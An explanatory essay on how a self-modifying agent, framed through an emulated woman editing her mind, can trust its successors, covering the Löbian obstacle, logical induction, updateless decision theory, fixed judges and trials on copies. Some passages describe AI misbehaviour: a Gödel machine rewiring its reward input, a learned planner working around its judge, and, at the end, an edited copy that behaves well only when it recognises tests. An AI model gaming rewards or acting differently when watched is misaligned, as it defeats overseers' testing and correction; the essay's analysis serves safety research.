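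An agent can't avoid the countdown by starting at infinity. It could use a system called T+ω, which lets it trust T+n for every whole number n. But its first successor must use T+n for some specific n, and the countdown starts from that n. Larger infinities fail too, because the numbers that label these systems can't decrease forever.

Each successor also loses some mathematical ability. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching monster, which usually grows new branches in reply. The player always wins eventually, whatever order she cuts the heads in. Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for whole numbers, can prove this for hydras of any one height, but not for all heights at once. PA+1 can, because it includes the assumption that PA's proofs are correct.

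The woman might never need a theorem about hydras. The countdown matters more. If she planned only a billion changes, she could start with T plus a billion, but her proof system would then get weaker with each change as she became more capable.

### Trust that never runs out

To avoid the countdown, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff tried an endless tower of systems, in which T₀ relies on proofs in T₁, T₁ relies on proofs in T₂, and so on. This fails, even though no system is set up to rely on its own proofs. Every level has axioms of the same form, so T₀ can turn any of its own proofs into a proof in T₁ by adding one to each level number. T₀ then accepts the result because it relies on T₁. In effect, T₀ relies on its own proofs, so by Löb's theorem it is inconsistent.

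One repair to the tower lets system Tₙ rely on Tₙ₊₁ only if the number n doesn't encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, a standard set of axioms for mathematics. (Logicians can encode any proof as a number.) If ZF is consistent, no number encodes such a proof, so each system can check its own n and then rely on the next system. But T₀ can't prove that the condition holds for every n, so it can't move all its proofs up a level.

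The drawback is that T₀ proves that ZF contains a contradiction, which hardly any mathematician believes. T₀ can prove that it would be inconsistent if the condition held for every n. It therefore also proves that the condition fails for some n, which means that ZF contains a contradiction. An agent that used T₀ would bet everything it owned that a long enough search would find the contradiction.

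Their other method, parametric polymorphism, adds an unknown whole number k to the system. The new axiom is

if k > 0 and the system proves φ, then φ is true with k − 1 in place of k.

If a successor proves that an action is safe for k steps, where k is positive, the agent that built it can conclude that the action is safe for k − 1 steps. Both agents use the same proof system, so the system doesn't get weaker from one version to the next.

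We can show by induction that the axiom is harmless for any value of k. If k is 0, the axiom has no effect, so it can't be false. Suppose all the system's axioms are true when k is some number n. Then everything the system proves is also true when k is n. That is all the axiom requires when k is n + 1, because it replaces k with k − 1. So the system's axioms are also true when k is n + 1, and repeating the argument covers every value of k.

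This argument is made from outside the system, where we can see that k could be a million or a billion, so the agents will remain safe for any number of steps we choose. The agent itself can't even prove that k is greater than 0. It's also unclear what k would mean to an agent, or what it would be like to believe that its actions are safe for an unspecified number of steps.

The two systems show that an agent can approve an endless series of successors without its standards of proof falling below a fixed minimum, but Yudkowsky and Herreshoff didn't offer either as the mind of a real agent. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the announcement of their paper, describes the problem as only partly solved. The methods depend on a theorem staying proved whatever the agent learns later, whereas new evidence can lower a probability.

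### Choosing a successor that is easy to verify

Steinhardt thought MIRI was making the problem too hard. In the thread where Fallenstein described the emulation, Steinhardt proposed a simple program that repeatedly chooses an action, updates its record of the state of the world and calculates its utility. The program can change itself by replacing the procedure that chooses actions. To accept a replacement, it has to prove that after some finite period the new procedure's utility will always be higher than the old one's would have been.

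Steinhardt pointed out that Rice's theorem doesn't rule out proving a successor faithful, because the agent can choose a successor it knows how to check. For example, it can build a simplified model by sorting the possible states of the world into a finite number of groups. The model includes a step from one group to another whenever some state in the first can lead to some state in the second. It may include steps that never happen, but it includes every step that can, and a computer can search all of it.

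For example, suppose fish are in danger when the oxygen in the water falls below 5 milligrams per litre. The pond program proposes to run the pump whenever the level is below 7. With the pump off, oxygen falls by at most 1 an hour, and with the pump on it never falls.

| Oxygen now | Pump | Possible levels an hour later |
|---|---|---|
| 7 or more | Off | 7 or more, or between 5 and 7 |
| Between 5 and 7 | On | 7 or more, or between 5 and 7 |
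| Below 5 | On | Any |

If the pond's oxygen level starts at 5 or higher, no series of steps in the table leads to danger. These three rows cover infinitely many oxygen levels and any length of time.

The method sometimes rejects good procedures. Suppose the pump can't keep up once the level is below 5.5. A pond that starts at 7 or more still never gets that low, because the pump comes on while the level is at least 6. But the middle group now contains some states that lead to danger, so the check fails. The program could split the group at 5.5 and try again.

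Steinhardt acknowledged that this kind of proof is fairly weak and might seem to hold an agent back, but said similar techniques had been very successful with complicated software. For harder cases, he would require each proposed change to come with a proof that it was safe. Some safe changes have no such proof, but he didn't think losing them would matter much.

Fallenstein answered that MIRI had started by requiring a proof. Steinhardt trusts the first agent because it accepts only changes that it has proved safe, and he assumes that any change proved safe really is safe. Fallenstein thought this was good reasoning, but the first agent needs to reason the same way about the second, and the Löbian obstacle prevents it.

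In the same comment, she asked him to consider the millionth agent in the series, which the 999,999th agent builds using design principles that the first agent can't understand. Nobody can examine the millionth agent's code at the start, since it doesn't exist yet. The first agent can only argue that the millionth will be safe because its builder makes only safe agents, because that builder's own builder did too, and so on back to the beginning. Each step of this argument requires one agent to trust another's reasoning.

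Steinhardt wasn't convinced that he used this sort of reasoning himself. He still wanted concrete examples, and said that the ones he knew from AI and software verification suggested the opposite. Fallenstein replied that she could describe simple logical agents that ran into the obstacle. She couldn't describe a realistic one because nobody knew how to build a realistic general AI.

Fallenstein also thought that software verification dealt with a different problem. It relies on facts about a particular program. For example, if a counter goes down on each pass through a loop, the loop must end. Fallenstein wanted a proof about a program that builds other programs, one of which may turn whatever it finds in the world into computers. She couldn't see how to extend Steinhardt's tools to that case.

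### The robot and the red button

Another commenter in the thread suggested a more concrete case. A robot arm works inside a box that contains cooking tools, ingredients for a cake, and a red button that kills a puppy. A planner decides what the arm should do, but a safety module vetoes any plan with more than a negligible chance of pressing the button. The module also vetoes plans whose outcomes it can't predict, so the arm may not throw a spoon that could bounce off a wall. The commenter assumes that the module and the hardware have no bugs.

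Suppose a robot bakes cakes that aren't very good, so somebody lets its planner rewrite all of the robot's code, including the safety module, as long as the current module approves. A commenter asked whether a puppy would still be safe around the robot, whether the module would allow merge sort to replace bubble sort, and whether it would allow changes large enough to matter.

The answers depend on the module's rule. Suppose the rule requires a proof that the puppy will survive everything the successor does. The successor moves its arm only when its own module has proved the move safe, so the present module must prove that such proofs are right. It can't do this in general, so it rejects merge sort, which keeps the puppy safe but doesn't improve the cakes.

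Now suppose the module accepts any successor that it can prove will veto everything the module would veto. Merge sort passes, as long as it doesn't use up time or memory that the module needs. So does a new planner, if the module can prove that the planner cannot move the arm without permission. The module doesn't have to understand how the planner invents recipes. Steinhardt's optimism looks justified here, because the robot could become a far better cook without anybody solving the Löbian obstacle. People can use a stronger system of logic than the module's to check that the module is reliable.

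But this rule never lets the module become less strict. Suppose the planner wants to toss an egg into a bowl, and a new module with a better understanding of physics would allow it. The present module can approve the new one if it can prove that the extra moves are safe, perhaps by grouping the egg's possible paths into a small model. It can't approve the new one just because the new one will be better at finding proofs. Fallenstein's objection applies to this kind of change, and an agent that wants to become much more capable will probably need many such changes.

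The module in the original story uses probabilities rather than proofs. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that Löb's theorem doesn't block agents that reason this way, although he didn't show that such agents approve successors like themselves.

### Does an agent need proofs at all?

One commenter objected that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had assumed that a self-modifying agent must reason by formal logic. The commenter argued that an agent could instead test its proposed successor in a simulation. Analysing the code would still help the agent find situations where the old and new versions behave differently, but it would never need to prove that its successor's reasoning is sound. The commenter gave an existing design called GOLUM as an example.

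The announcement argues for proof because each change that an agent has only tested adds a new chance of failure, whereas a proof from true axioms adds almost none. It limits this argument to certain changes early in an agent's development, including changes to code that affects how the agent represents or interprets its goals. These changes take place inside a computer chip, which follows its rules closely enough for proofs about it to be useful.

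This gives the woman a reason to prefer proofs where she can get them, but it doesn't show that tests are useless elsewhere. She can't prove anything about most of the edits she would like to make, so for those edits she has to either rely on imperfect evidence or not make them.

Another critic, commenting on the announcement, doubted that the research would ever matter. He suggested that there might be ten billion equally plausible models of a future AI system, so work on one of them would probably be wasted. He said he could just as well model a self-improving AI system as the Chinese economy, or as a chess program that adjusts how it scores positions. Yudkowsky replied that an exact model is useful even if it's wrong, because people can say precisely what it fails to do.

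The announcement compares the work to describing a perfect chess player with unlimited computing power. Such a description is far from enough to build Deep Blue, the program that beat the world champion in 1997, but anyone who can't give one doesn't understand the game well enough to build any chess program. The comparison is fair for agents that rely on proof. It would be less relevant if capable agents turned out to trust their successors for other reasons, as people usually do.

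### What a proof leaves out

Even a flawless proof establishes only what its statement covers. The people who wrote the safety module wanted to protect the puppy, but Athena's guarantee is only that the robot will never press the red button. The robot could still burn a cake and fill the box with smoke, killing the puppy without breaking any of the module's rules.

The same thing can happen to a Gödel machine. If its reward rises by 3 whenever two input bits are both 1, the machine may prove that it should rewire the input so that both are always 1. Schmidhuber mentions worlds in which a machine does best by repeating one rewarding action forever, as quickly as possible. It may then delete most of its original software, including the proof searcher. This is a provable improvement by the machine's own utility function, so a designer who had hoped for something else would find no error in the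 logic.

The woman's largest problem with proof is that she has no formal definition of kindness to give a proof checker. She could perhaps prove that her successor will satisfy a rough substitute, such as answering every message from a friend within a day. But the successor could do that without being kind, for example by sending the same cheerful sentence every time.

Hardware errors can also undermine a proof. If a stray particle flips a bit in memory, a proof that assumes perfect memory no longer describes the machine. Schmidhuber considers a version of his machine that allows for this by replacing theorems that are certain with statements that are true with some probability. He thinks this may be the most realistic approach because all physical hardware makes errors.

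Random errors are fairly easy to control, since a second computer can repeat every check. But if both computers have the same design fault, the second adds no protection against that fault.

Finally, a proof about what will happen in the world depends on a model of the world. The robot's module might assume that only the arm can press the button. If a mixer's vibration shakes a rolling pin off a shelf, the pin could press the button even though every theorem about the arm is still correct.

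Learning doesn't necessarily repair a bad model. The Gödel machine can use its observations in proofs to find which of its candidate descriptions of the environment fits best. If the true description isn't among the candidates, observations won't add it. The machine may also replace its axioms with theorems that follow from them, but this adds no information about the world.

Proof is most useful to the woman for narrow properties that she can state exactly and that depend mainly on software. She could try to prove that a new search tool cannot write to her memory, or that no program she installs can send the command that deletes her friends' backup of her. Neither proof would show that her successor is kind, but they would protect her from some ways an edit could go wrong without requiring her to predict anything about a cleverer mind.

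## Can an agent trust a successor without proof?

A proof can protect the emulated woman only from dangers that she can state exactly. For other dangers, she has to trust her successor on weaker grounds, as patients trust surgeons whose decisions they couldn't make themselves.

### Trusting the way a successor chooses

Suppose a chess player pays a programmer to write a program that plays better than she does. She can't predict all its moves, because if she could, she could play them herself and be just as strong. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* names this limit after the novelist Vernor Vinge. As the program improves, the player becomes less sure of its next move but more sure that it will win. If its rating is 400 points above hers, the standard formula predicts that it will score about 91 per cent against her, though she may guess fewer than half of its moves.

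As one reader of the article objected, a person could in principle predict the program's every move by working through its calculations on paper. But Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so a person working through one position a second would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its search. This method is too slow for anyone who has to decide in a reasonable time.

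The player can check how the program chooses its moves. It lists the legal moves, looks at the possible replies, scores the resulting positions and plays the move that leads to the best score. If the programmer has put a minus sign in the wrong place, the program will search just as effectively for losing moves. She can find that mistake by reading one line of code, without understanding any of the program's moves. According to the wiki article *Vingean reflection*, Deep Blue's programmers trusted it on similar grounds, having reasoned about how it searched and concluded that it was trying to win. A player who decides to think for another minute reasons about herself in the same way. She doesn't know what she will think of, but she expects her thoughts to be aimed at winning.

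In *Vingean Reflection* (2015), Fallenstein and Soares asked how an agent could reason this way about much more intelligent versions of itself. The usual mathematical model of a rational agent doesn't help here, because it assumes that the agent already knows everything that follows from what it knows. Such an agent could read the chess program's code and immediately know every move. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced the paper, Fallenstein and Soares thought that real agents were unlikely to base all their behaviour on formal proofs, but that proofs were the best available model of abstract reasoning about a successor.

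Judging a successor is easier in chess because the rules define a win exactly, so the player knows which sign is correct. The woman can study how her successor will weigh options, but no line of code defines what counts as winning for her.

### When to believe your future self

In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a rule for trusting one's own later beliefs, which he called the reflection principle. Write P(A) for how likely a person thinks A is. The principle is:

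P_today(A, given that P_tomorrow(A) = x) = x.

If the chess player somehow learned that tomorrow she will think a win 80 per cent likely, she should think so today. Usually she doesn't know what she will think tomorrow, so she has to average over the possibilities:

P_today(A) = the expected value of P_tomorrow(A).

Suppose she will find out tomorrow which of two equally likely opponents she faces. She would give herself an 80 per cent chance of winning against one and 40 per cent against the other. Her estimate today should therefore be the average, 60 per cent. If she said 50, she would expect to raise her estimate tomorrow, on average, so she should raise it now.

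The principle fails when tomorrow's self will know less or reason worse. William Talbott gave the example of someone who had spaghetti for dinner tonight and is almost certain of it. A year from now she will have forgotten, and if she eats spaghetti one evening in ten, she will think it only 10 per cent likely that she had it tonight, but that gives her no reason to doubt it now. David Christensen imagined a drug that makes people sure they can fly. Someone who has just swallowed it should expect to become sure that she can fly, but she shouldn't believe it now.

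An edit to the woman's mind could be like the drug. Suppose she thinks it 90 per cent likely that the edit will preserve her values, and a faithful successor would be 99 per cent sure that it had. If a successor whose values had drifted would be just as sure, her successor's confidence gives her no information about whether the edit preserved her values. She should therefore stay at 90 per cent, although the reflection principle requires her to raise her estimate to 99.

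The principle also covers only beliefs. A successor could be right about every fact and still want something the woman would hate.

### A market that learns to trust itself

If an agent can't assume that its later reasoning will be good, perhaps it can learn this from experience. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that does so for mathematics. It assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language and revises these day by day as it receives more theorems.

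Ordinary probability theory does not allow this kind of doubt. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows from arithmetic, so the laws of probability require a perfect reasoner to be at least as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2, even if it has never calculated the digit. Garrabrant and colleagues replaced those laws with a weaker requirement about betting. Each statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and the algorithm's probability for the statement is the price at which it will buy or sell the share. The algorithm is a logical inductor if, roughly, no trading program that runs reasonably fast can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited sum. If the inductor kept pricing "this digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents for one digit after another, a trader could sell every share and make about 20 cents on each on average,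 so the price has to approach 10 cents.

The inductor follows the reflection principle for a similar reason. Suppose it regularly sold shares for 50 cents while expecting to price them at 60 cents later. A trader could buy them now, sell them later and keep the difference. Because the inductor can't let a trader do this forever, its current prices must approach the prices it expects to set later.

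The result called self-trust is stronger. In simplified notation, for a statement φ, an early day n and a later day m,

P_n(φ, given that P_m(φ) > p) ≳ p,

where ≳ means "at least, apart from an error that shrinks to nothing as n grows". If the inductor learns that after more thought it will consider φ more than 90 per cent likely, it already considers φ at least about 90 per cent likely. It doesn't need to know what argument will persuade it, just as the chess player doesn't need to know the program's next move.

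This works even for sentences that refer to themselves. One example is "today's price for this sentence is below 50 cents". If the price were clearly below 50 cents, the sentence would be true and traders would buy. If it were clearly above, the sentence would be false and they would sell. The price therefore settles so close to 50 cents that no trader can exploit the difference. A price can settle anywhere between true and false, whereas a proof system can only prove a sentence, refute it or leave it undecided.

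The inductor's trust in formal systems is limited in a similar way. It comes to expect that Peano arithmetic will produce no contradiction in proofs of up to a million symbols, or any other length it can compute. But the probability it assigns to Peano arithmetic being consistent in general stays strictly between 0 and 1 forever. Garrabrant and colleagues also show that it learns to distrust inconsistent systems fairly quickly, even those whose shortest contradiction is extremely long. An algorithm that trusted every system until someone refuted it would trust the inconsistent ones for much longer.

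These results describe what happens eventually, but the woman has to make her first edit with the judgement she has now. Garrabrant and colleagues admit that their guarantees about how soon the results hold are poor, and the inductor's early prices can be almost anything. The self-trust result also concerns one algorithm that keeps running, so it doesn't cover an inductor that replaces its own pricing method.

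*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) considers self-trust in a reasoner that estimates quantities from arguments that fall short of proof. Such an estimator would trust itself if it raised its estimate upon learning that a good argument for a high estimate exists, even before seeing the argument. Löb's theorem doesn't seem to rule this out, but the suggestion is tentative because nobody yet has a clear picture of how the estimator would work.

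### From trusting beliefs to trusting actions

Logical induction assigns probabilities but doesn't choose actions. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* explains why this leaves the harder part of the problem unsolved. An agent that asks another for an opinion can hear it before deciding what to do, but an agent that permits another to act has to accept in advance every judgement the other will ever make. If the second agent may only think, the problem reduces to one that already has a solution in the paper.

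The woman could use this by running her successor as an adviser for a while and making the final decisions herself. But that only postpones the larger question, because she can't check much of the advice of a successor cleverer than she is, and she eventually wants to become that successor.

Demski and colleagues consider agents that act, and say that one agent trusts another if it doesn't prefer to modify the other when it has the chance. The two agents may be the same person at different times. Trust depends on which modifications are available, so the woman might trust her successor only because none of the three edits she can think of looks like an improvement.

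This definition helps explain why agents that maximise expected utility can avoid the Löbian obstacle. A proof-based agent needs a guarantee that whatever its successor proves safe is safe. An expected-utility agent only has to compare leaving its successor alone with changing it, so it can prefer to leave alone a successor it expects to make some mistakes, as long as it doesn't expect any change to do better. But avoiding the obstacle doesn't show that such an agent will trust its successors. Demski and colleagues tried to find conditions under which it would trust them.

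### Choosing as you would have promised to choose

Many agents have an obvious reason to modify themselves. They expect to break promises they would like to keep. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, he gives the agent $100, but only if it would have paid after heads. Before the toss, being an agent that pays has an expected value of ½ × $100 − ½ × $10, or $45. Once the agent sees heads, paying just costs it $10. An agent that would refuse then would gain by rewriting itself beforehand to pay.

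Updateless decision theory (UDT), which the computer engineer Wei Dai introduced in 2009, removes this reason. An agent that follows UDT does whatever it would have wanted to commit to before it learned anything, so it pays. Demski and colleagues study two versions. Here u stands for utility and E for an average over the agent's beliefs before any observations.

- **UDT 1.0** takes one situation at a time. In situation o, it picks the action a with the highest E(u, given that I do a in situation o).
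- **UDT 1.1** picks a whole policy π at once, the one with the highest E(u, given that my policy is π).

UDT 1.0 can fail to cooperate with itself. In one of the paper's examples, the agent presses a red or green button, forgets which it pressed, and then chooses again, knowing that this is the second time. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If the agent thinks the other choice will be red with probability r, red is worth 5r and green is worth 10(1 − r), so it presses red when r is above two thirds. If it does this both times, it gets $5 when it could have had $10. UDT 1.1 compares complete plans for both choices, so it presses green both times.

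Demski and colleagues give a short proof of trust for UDT 1.1. They assume that the world is fair, meaning that results depend on what the agent does and not on how it is built. A fair world may punish an agent for walking east, but not for running on software written in C++. For any plan that includes self-modification, there is another plan that produces the same behavior without it. Instead of rewiring itself with a soldering iron, for example, a robot could pretend to use the iron and then behave exactly as the rewired robot would have. In a fair world the two plans are worth the same, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

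Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because a UDT 1.1 agent makes all its decisions in a single calculation. Like a chess player who has already worked out a reply to every possible move, its later self makes no new decisions, so the agent has no later decisions to trust.

UDT 1.0 leaves later decisions to later selves. Demski and colleagues first prove that it won't prefer to modify itself if it never falls into traps like the red button. But they say that the agent then trusts itself because of a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its own decisions are good. Their third theorem tries to do better. Suppose the woman follows UDT 1.0 and can fix today how she will answer a particular request tomorrow. The proof shows that she gains nothing by fixing it:

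1. Fixing the answer is worth the same as acting normally today and happening to give that answer tomorrow.
2. This is worth no more than the best possible combination of something she does today and an answer she gives tomorrow.
3. She expects a search for the best combination to find something at least that good.
4. Tomorrow's answer will be the one from that combination, even though she will choose it separately.
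5. She knows that tomorrow's self will choose in this way, so she can leave the answer to her.

She never needs to predict the answer. She knows only the rule her later self will use to choose, as Vingean reflection requires.

Each step except the second depends on an assumption, and a further assumption concerns which modifications are possible. Demski and colleagues don't ask whether a person could verify these assumptions, so the last column below is an inference.

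| Assumption | What it means for the woman | Could she check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Limited self-modification | Each edit fixes one response and can't force further edits | Yes, and most edits to a brain would fail |
| Fine-grained fairness | Fixing a response is worth the same as giving it without the edit | Partly, by looking for people who treat edited minds differently |
| Faith in joint argmax | She expects tomorrow's best choice to be worth at least as much as if she had already found it | Only by comparing old forecasts with results |
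| Action coordination | Decisions that she makes separately fit together | For some pairs of decisions, but not for all |
| Knowledge of decision procedure | She is certain that she always picks the action with the highest expected utility | Yes, and it is false |

The third assumption is stronger than it looks. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and they call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle. Their limit on modifications is also severe. They think it can be relaxed, but that some limit will remain for any agent that learns from experience, because such an agent can't observe the full consequences of a permanent change in a finite time.

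Two further gaps matter more to the woman. The theorem uses the agent's own beliefs throughout, so a badly mistaken agent can meet its assumptions and be content with a terrible successor. It also shows only that she won't strictly prefer to change herself, whereas she wants to know which changes she may safely make. Still, if she notices that she wants to restrict her later self's choices, she can infer that at least one of the assumptions has failed and look for it.

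### What has followed since

"Understanding Trust" ends with a plan to replace the ideal reasoner with something like a logical inductor, whose reasoning is unfinished and which takes that into account. This creates a new difficulty for UDT. An updateless agent acts as its earliest self would have wished, but an inductor's earliest beliefs are practically arbitrary, so the agent would be letting its most ignorant self make all its decisions.

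Demski and colleagues want such an agent to use what it has learned unless it has a good reason not to. They illustrate this with a version of the coin game in which the coin may be biased and the predictor lets you watch some practice tosses. If he decides about the $100 by asking what you would do after seeing those tosses, you should use them, and pay only if the chance of heads is below 10/11. If he instead averages over all the practice tosses you might have seen, you should ignore them and pay. They conjecture that adding some conditions on the inductor would produce this behaviour in general, but they have not proved it.

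Demski has kept working on the problem. In notes posted online in October, abramdemski (2025), he describes Scott Garrabrant's suggestion for improving the theorems by letting different instances of a UDT agent communicate. In the button game, one message between the two choices would be enough. Demski's first proof sketch was wrong, and he restarted the formal version several times. *Abram Demski*, his page for the AI safety research training programme MATS, proposes a different approach, studying agents that do update on what they learn. One logical inductor would represent the progress of human science and philosophy and another the progress of AI, and the question would be when one should trust the other. This is closer to the woman's situation, in which a slower reasoner has to decide whether to rely on a faster one.

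### The button that nobody presses

An agent can also trust a successor too easily. For example, each agent in an endless line might be able to press a button or leave it to the next. They all want somebody to press it eventually and don't care when. The first agent reasons that the second wants the same thing, and so will either press the button or leave it to someone who will. The first therefore leaves it to the second. Every later agent reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

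In the procrastination paradox, each agent in a line of successors leaves a button for a later one to press. Every agent is sure that someone will press it, and none ever sees anything that contradicts this. *Embedded Agency* contrasts this with the Löbian obstacle. Agents that trust their later selves because they trust their own proofs end up with contradictions, while agents that do so without a reason usually avoid contradictions but can believe false things and put off their work forever.

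The problem appears in formal logic too. Yudkowsky's *The Procrastination Paradox* describes a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong about an endless series of theories, each of which includes Peano arithmetic and proves that the next is sound. Such theories can be true only of number systems that contain extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary whole number. A theory like this can prove that somebody presses the button at some step, even though nobody presses it at any ordinary step.

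Using probabilities doesn't remove the problem either. The post *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* gives the agents an oracle that correctly answers questions about the probable behaviour of programs, including those that consult the oracle. Each agent has to press the button only if the oracle gives less than a 100 per cent chance that a later agent will. The oracle can consistently answer "100 per cent" to every agent, in which case none of them has to press the button.

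The reasoning goes wrong because each agent's confidence depends on the next agent's, and the chain never reaches anyone who acts. A finite line avoids this problem because the last agent has nobody to rely on and presses the button. The problem also goes away if agents prefer an earlier press. Suppose a press is worth 1 if it happens at once and loses 1 per cent of its value with each step of delay. If an agent thinks waiting is worth 0.9, it must expect the situation to be worth at least 0.9/0.99, or about 0.909, to the next agent. If nobody presses, the required value keeps growing, and after 11 steps it exceeds 1, the most any outcome is worth. So the agents can't all go on waiting. A small chance that each successor will break down before it acts has much the same effect.

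Some readers of the post doubted the need to worry about infinite lines of agents. One reply was that a person sees immediately that she ought to press the button, so a theory without this result doesn't capture how people reason. Discounting implies that a flourishing civilisation that lasts long enough before dying is almost as good as one that never ends, and not everyone accepts that.

A finite form of this problem could easily happen to the woman. Suppose she suspects that an early edit dulled her sympathy, and checking would take her a month. The next version of her could do it in two weeks, so she leaves the check to that version, who leaves it to the next, who would need only one week, and so on. Each delay looks sensible because it saves time, but meanwhile the dulled sympathy affects every edit they make, including edits that make them less interested in checking. She can prevent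 this by naming a particular version who must do the check, even if a later version could do it much faster.

### Keeping the top level fixed

An agent could avoid some of these problems by never changing its top level, such as the rule that accepts or rejects edits, and improving only the parts below it. The top level would then never have to approve its own replacement, so it wouldn't need to decide whether to trust a copy of its own reasoning. The robot's safety module in the last section worked this way as long as it kept its veto.

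*SGM* (2025) describes a design of this kind, a "statistical Gödel machine" that uses tests in place of Schmidhuber's proofs. Before each test, the machine sets αₖ, the largest chance it will allow of accepting change number k when the change is not an improvement. The allowances have to satisfy

α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + … ≤ δ.

The chance that the machine ever accepts a change that isn't an improvement is then at most δ, however many changes it considers. The proof uses the fact that the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances, whether or not the events are independent.

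For example, if δ is 5 per cent and the allowances shrink in proportion to 1/k², the first change gets an allowance of about 3 per cent and the billionth about 3 in 10²⁰. In many tests, the chance of a false result falls exponentially with the number of trials, so the billionth change would need only about 13 times as many trials as the first to detect an improvement of the same size. A fixed rule can therefore deal with compounding risk much better than the woman could by trying to judge each edit a little more carefully.

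The guarantee applies to a fixed score. If the score omits something the woman values, she can lose it even if every change is validly accepted. The tests also don't compare the full consequences of accepting a change with those of rejecting it, so an improvement today can still lead the search to a dead end.

A fixed judge is also easy to exploit, because whatever proposes the changes can learn how it decides. *The Self-Improvement Problem* proves that no judge that always gives an answer can accept every improvement and reject everything else. The proof uses the same kind of self-referential candidate that defeats any checker of well-behaved AI systems. Letting the judge flip coins doesn't help, because if it were wrong at most a third of the time, a program without randomness could go through every possible sequence of flips, take the more common answer, and always be right, which the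 proof rules out.

The paper recovers the guarantee by limiting how long the judge tests each candidate and how many candidates it considers, but the guarantee covers only what happens during the tests. Suppose the judge watches each new version for an hour, and each version scores one point more than the last during that hour but two points less afterwards. The judge correctly accepts ten successive versions. The measured score rises by 10, while the true score, which includes what happens after the hour, falls by 10.

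Freezing the top level may not keep it in control either. A learning process that is free to discover powerful methods may discover a planner with its own aims, including preferences about how the system should change. Such a planner could look for ways around the judge even if nobody had edited the judge. Showing that unlimited training would eliminate such planners would not help much, because a useful system starts acting long before then.

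A fixed top level therefore works best for rules that take little understanding to apply, such as a limit on total risk or a ban on deleting the backup. It is much less suitable as the only judge of the woman's values. Keeping her present judgement in charge for ever would mean assessing edits with less and less understanding of them, and would preserve any mistakes she makes now about what matters. She could allow changes to the top level under special conditions, such as her friends' agreement. But then it would no longer be fixed, and for those changes she would again have to decide whether to trust a successor whose judgement differs from her own.

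## What can trials on copies show?

A fixed rule can limit the damage from a bad edit, but the emulated woman would also like to know what an edit will do to her before she adopts it. Unlike ordinary people, she can try the edit on a copy of herself and watch what the copy does.

### How to run a trial

1. The woman saves her present state and keeps the save where no copy can write to it.
2. She chooses some test situations and writes down what would count as a failure in each.
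3. She starts two copies from the save and makes the edit to one of them.
4. Both copies go through the same situations.
5. A friend who doesn't know which copy has the edit compares what they did.
6. The woman adopts the edit or discards it.

The unedited copy shows how she would have acted without the edit. If the edited copy is short with a friend in 4 of 100 conversations and the unedited copy is short with him in 5, those 4 are not evidence that the edit did damage. Writing down beforehand what counts as a failure makes it harder for her to excuse a bad result from an edit she was hoping to adopt.

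If she discards the edit, she loses little except computing time, though the edited copy may want to go on living, so she might pause it instead of deleting it. But discarding the edit undoes only what happened inside the computer. In *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, a survey of robots that learn to improve themselves, Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out that rolling back a robot's software doesn't repair an object it has broken. The woman can't unsend a cruel letter by restoring a saved copy either. So she has to run the riskier trials in simulated surroundings, which may differ from the real ones.

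### How many trials are enough?

Suppose the edited copy would act badly in a share p of the situations the woman will later meet, and each trial is a random choice from those situations. The chance that n trials produce no failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is large, a clean run would be a surprising piece of luck. Statisticians often rule out any value of p that would give such a run less than a 5 per cent chance. The largest value left is the one for which

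(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

After 300 trials without a failure, she can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. To lower the bound to 1 in 10 billion, the level she needs for a billion changes, she would have to run about 30 billion trials without a failure. If each trial took a minute, testing a single edit this way would take one copy 57,000 years, or a thousand copies 57 years.

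A single failure in n trials raises the bound to about 4.7/n. If she fixes the fault, she needs to test the edit on new situations. The 3/n rule doesn't apply to a clean run on the same situations, because she has fitted the edit to them.

The rule is about how often the copy acts badly, not the chance that the edit has spoiled her values. A copy with spoiled values would probably act badly quite often, in which case a short test is enough. If it acts badly in a share q of situations, it passes all n trials with probability (1 − q)ⁿ.

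| Share of situations in which the spoiled copy acts badly | Trials that leave a 1 in 10 billion chance of missing it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 219 |
| 1 in 100 | about 2,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 230,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion | about 23 billion |

So a few hundred trials will almost certainly expose a copy that has become generally callous. She needs a huge number to catch a copy that nearly always behaves well but would do something terrible in a rare situation, such as being left alone with the only backup of a rival. She can reduce the number by staging such situations instead of waiting for them to come up at random, but she can only stage the ones she thinks of.

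### Faults that more trials won't find

If the test leaves out a kind of situation that makes up 1 per cent of her life, the copy might fail every time that situation arises. The bound is then about 1 per cent plus 3/n, so no number of clean trials can bring it below 1 per cent.

Repeating a short test also won't reveal a fault that takes time to develop. A million copies that each live for one day have about 2,700 years of experience in total, but none has lived longer than a day. A one-month trial would have missed most of the compulsions that Parkinson's patients developed on dopamine agonists. An emulation has an advantage over a patient, because a fast computer could run one edited copy through ten simulated years in an afternoon. Ten years would change anybody, so she would also need to run an unedited copy for the same period as a comparison.

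The hardest fault to find in a copy is that it behaves differently when somebody is testing it. The edited copy remembers everything up to the save, including the woman's plan to run trials. If its values have changed, it has a reason to protect the new ones, and the easiest way is to act as she hopes until she adopts the edit. Such a copy could pass a billion trials just by recognising them, so clean results wouldn't show that the edit had preserved its values.

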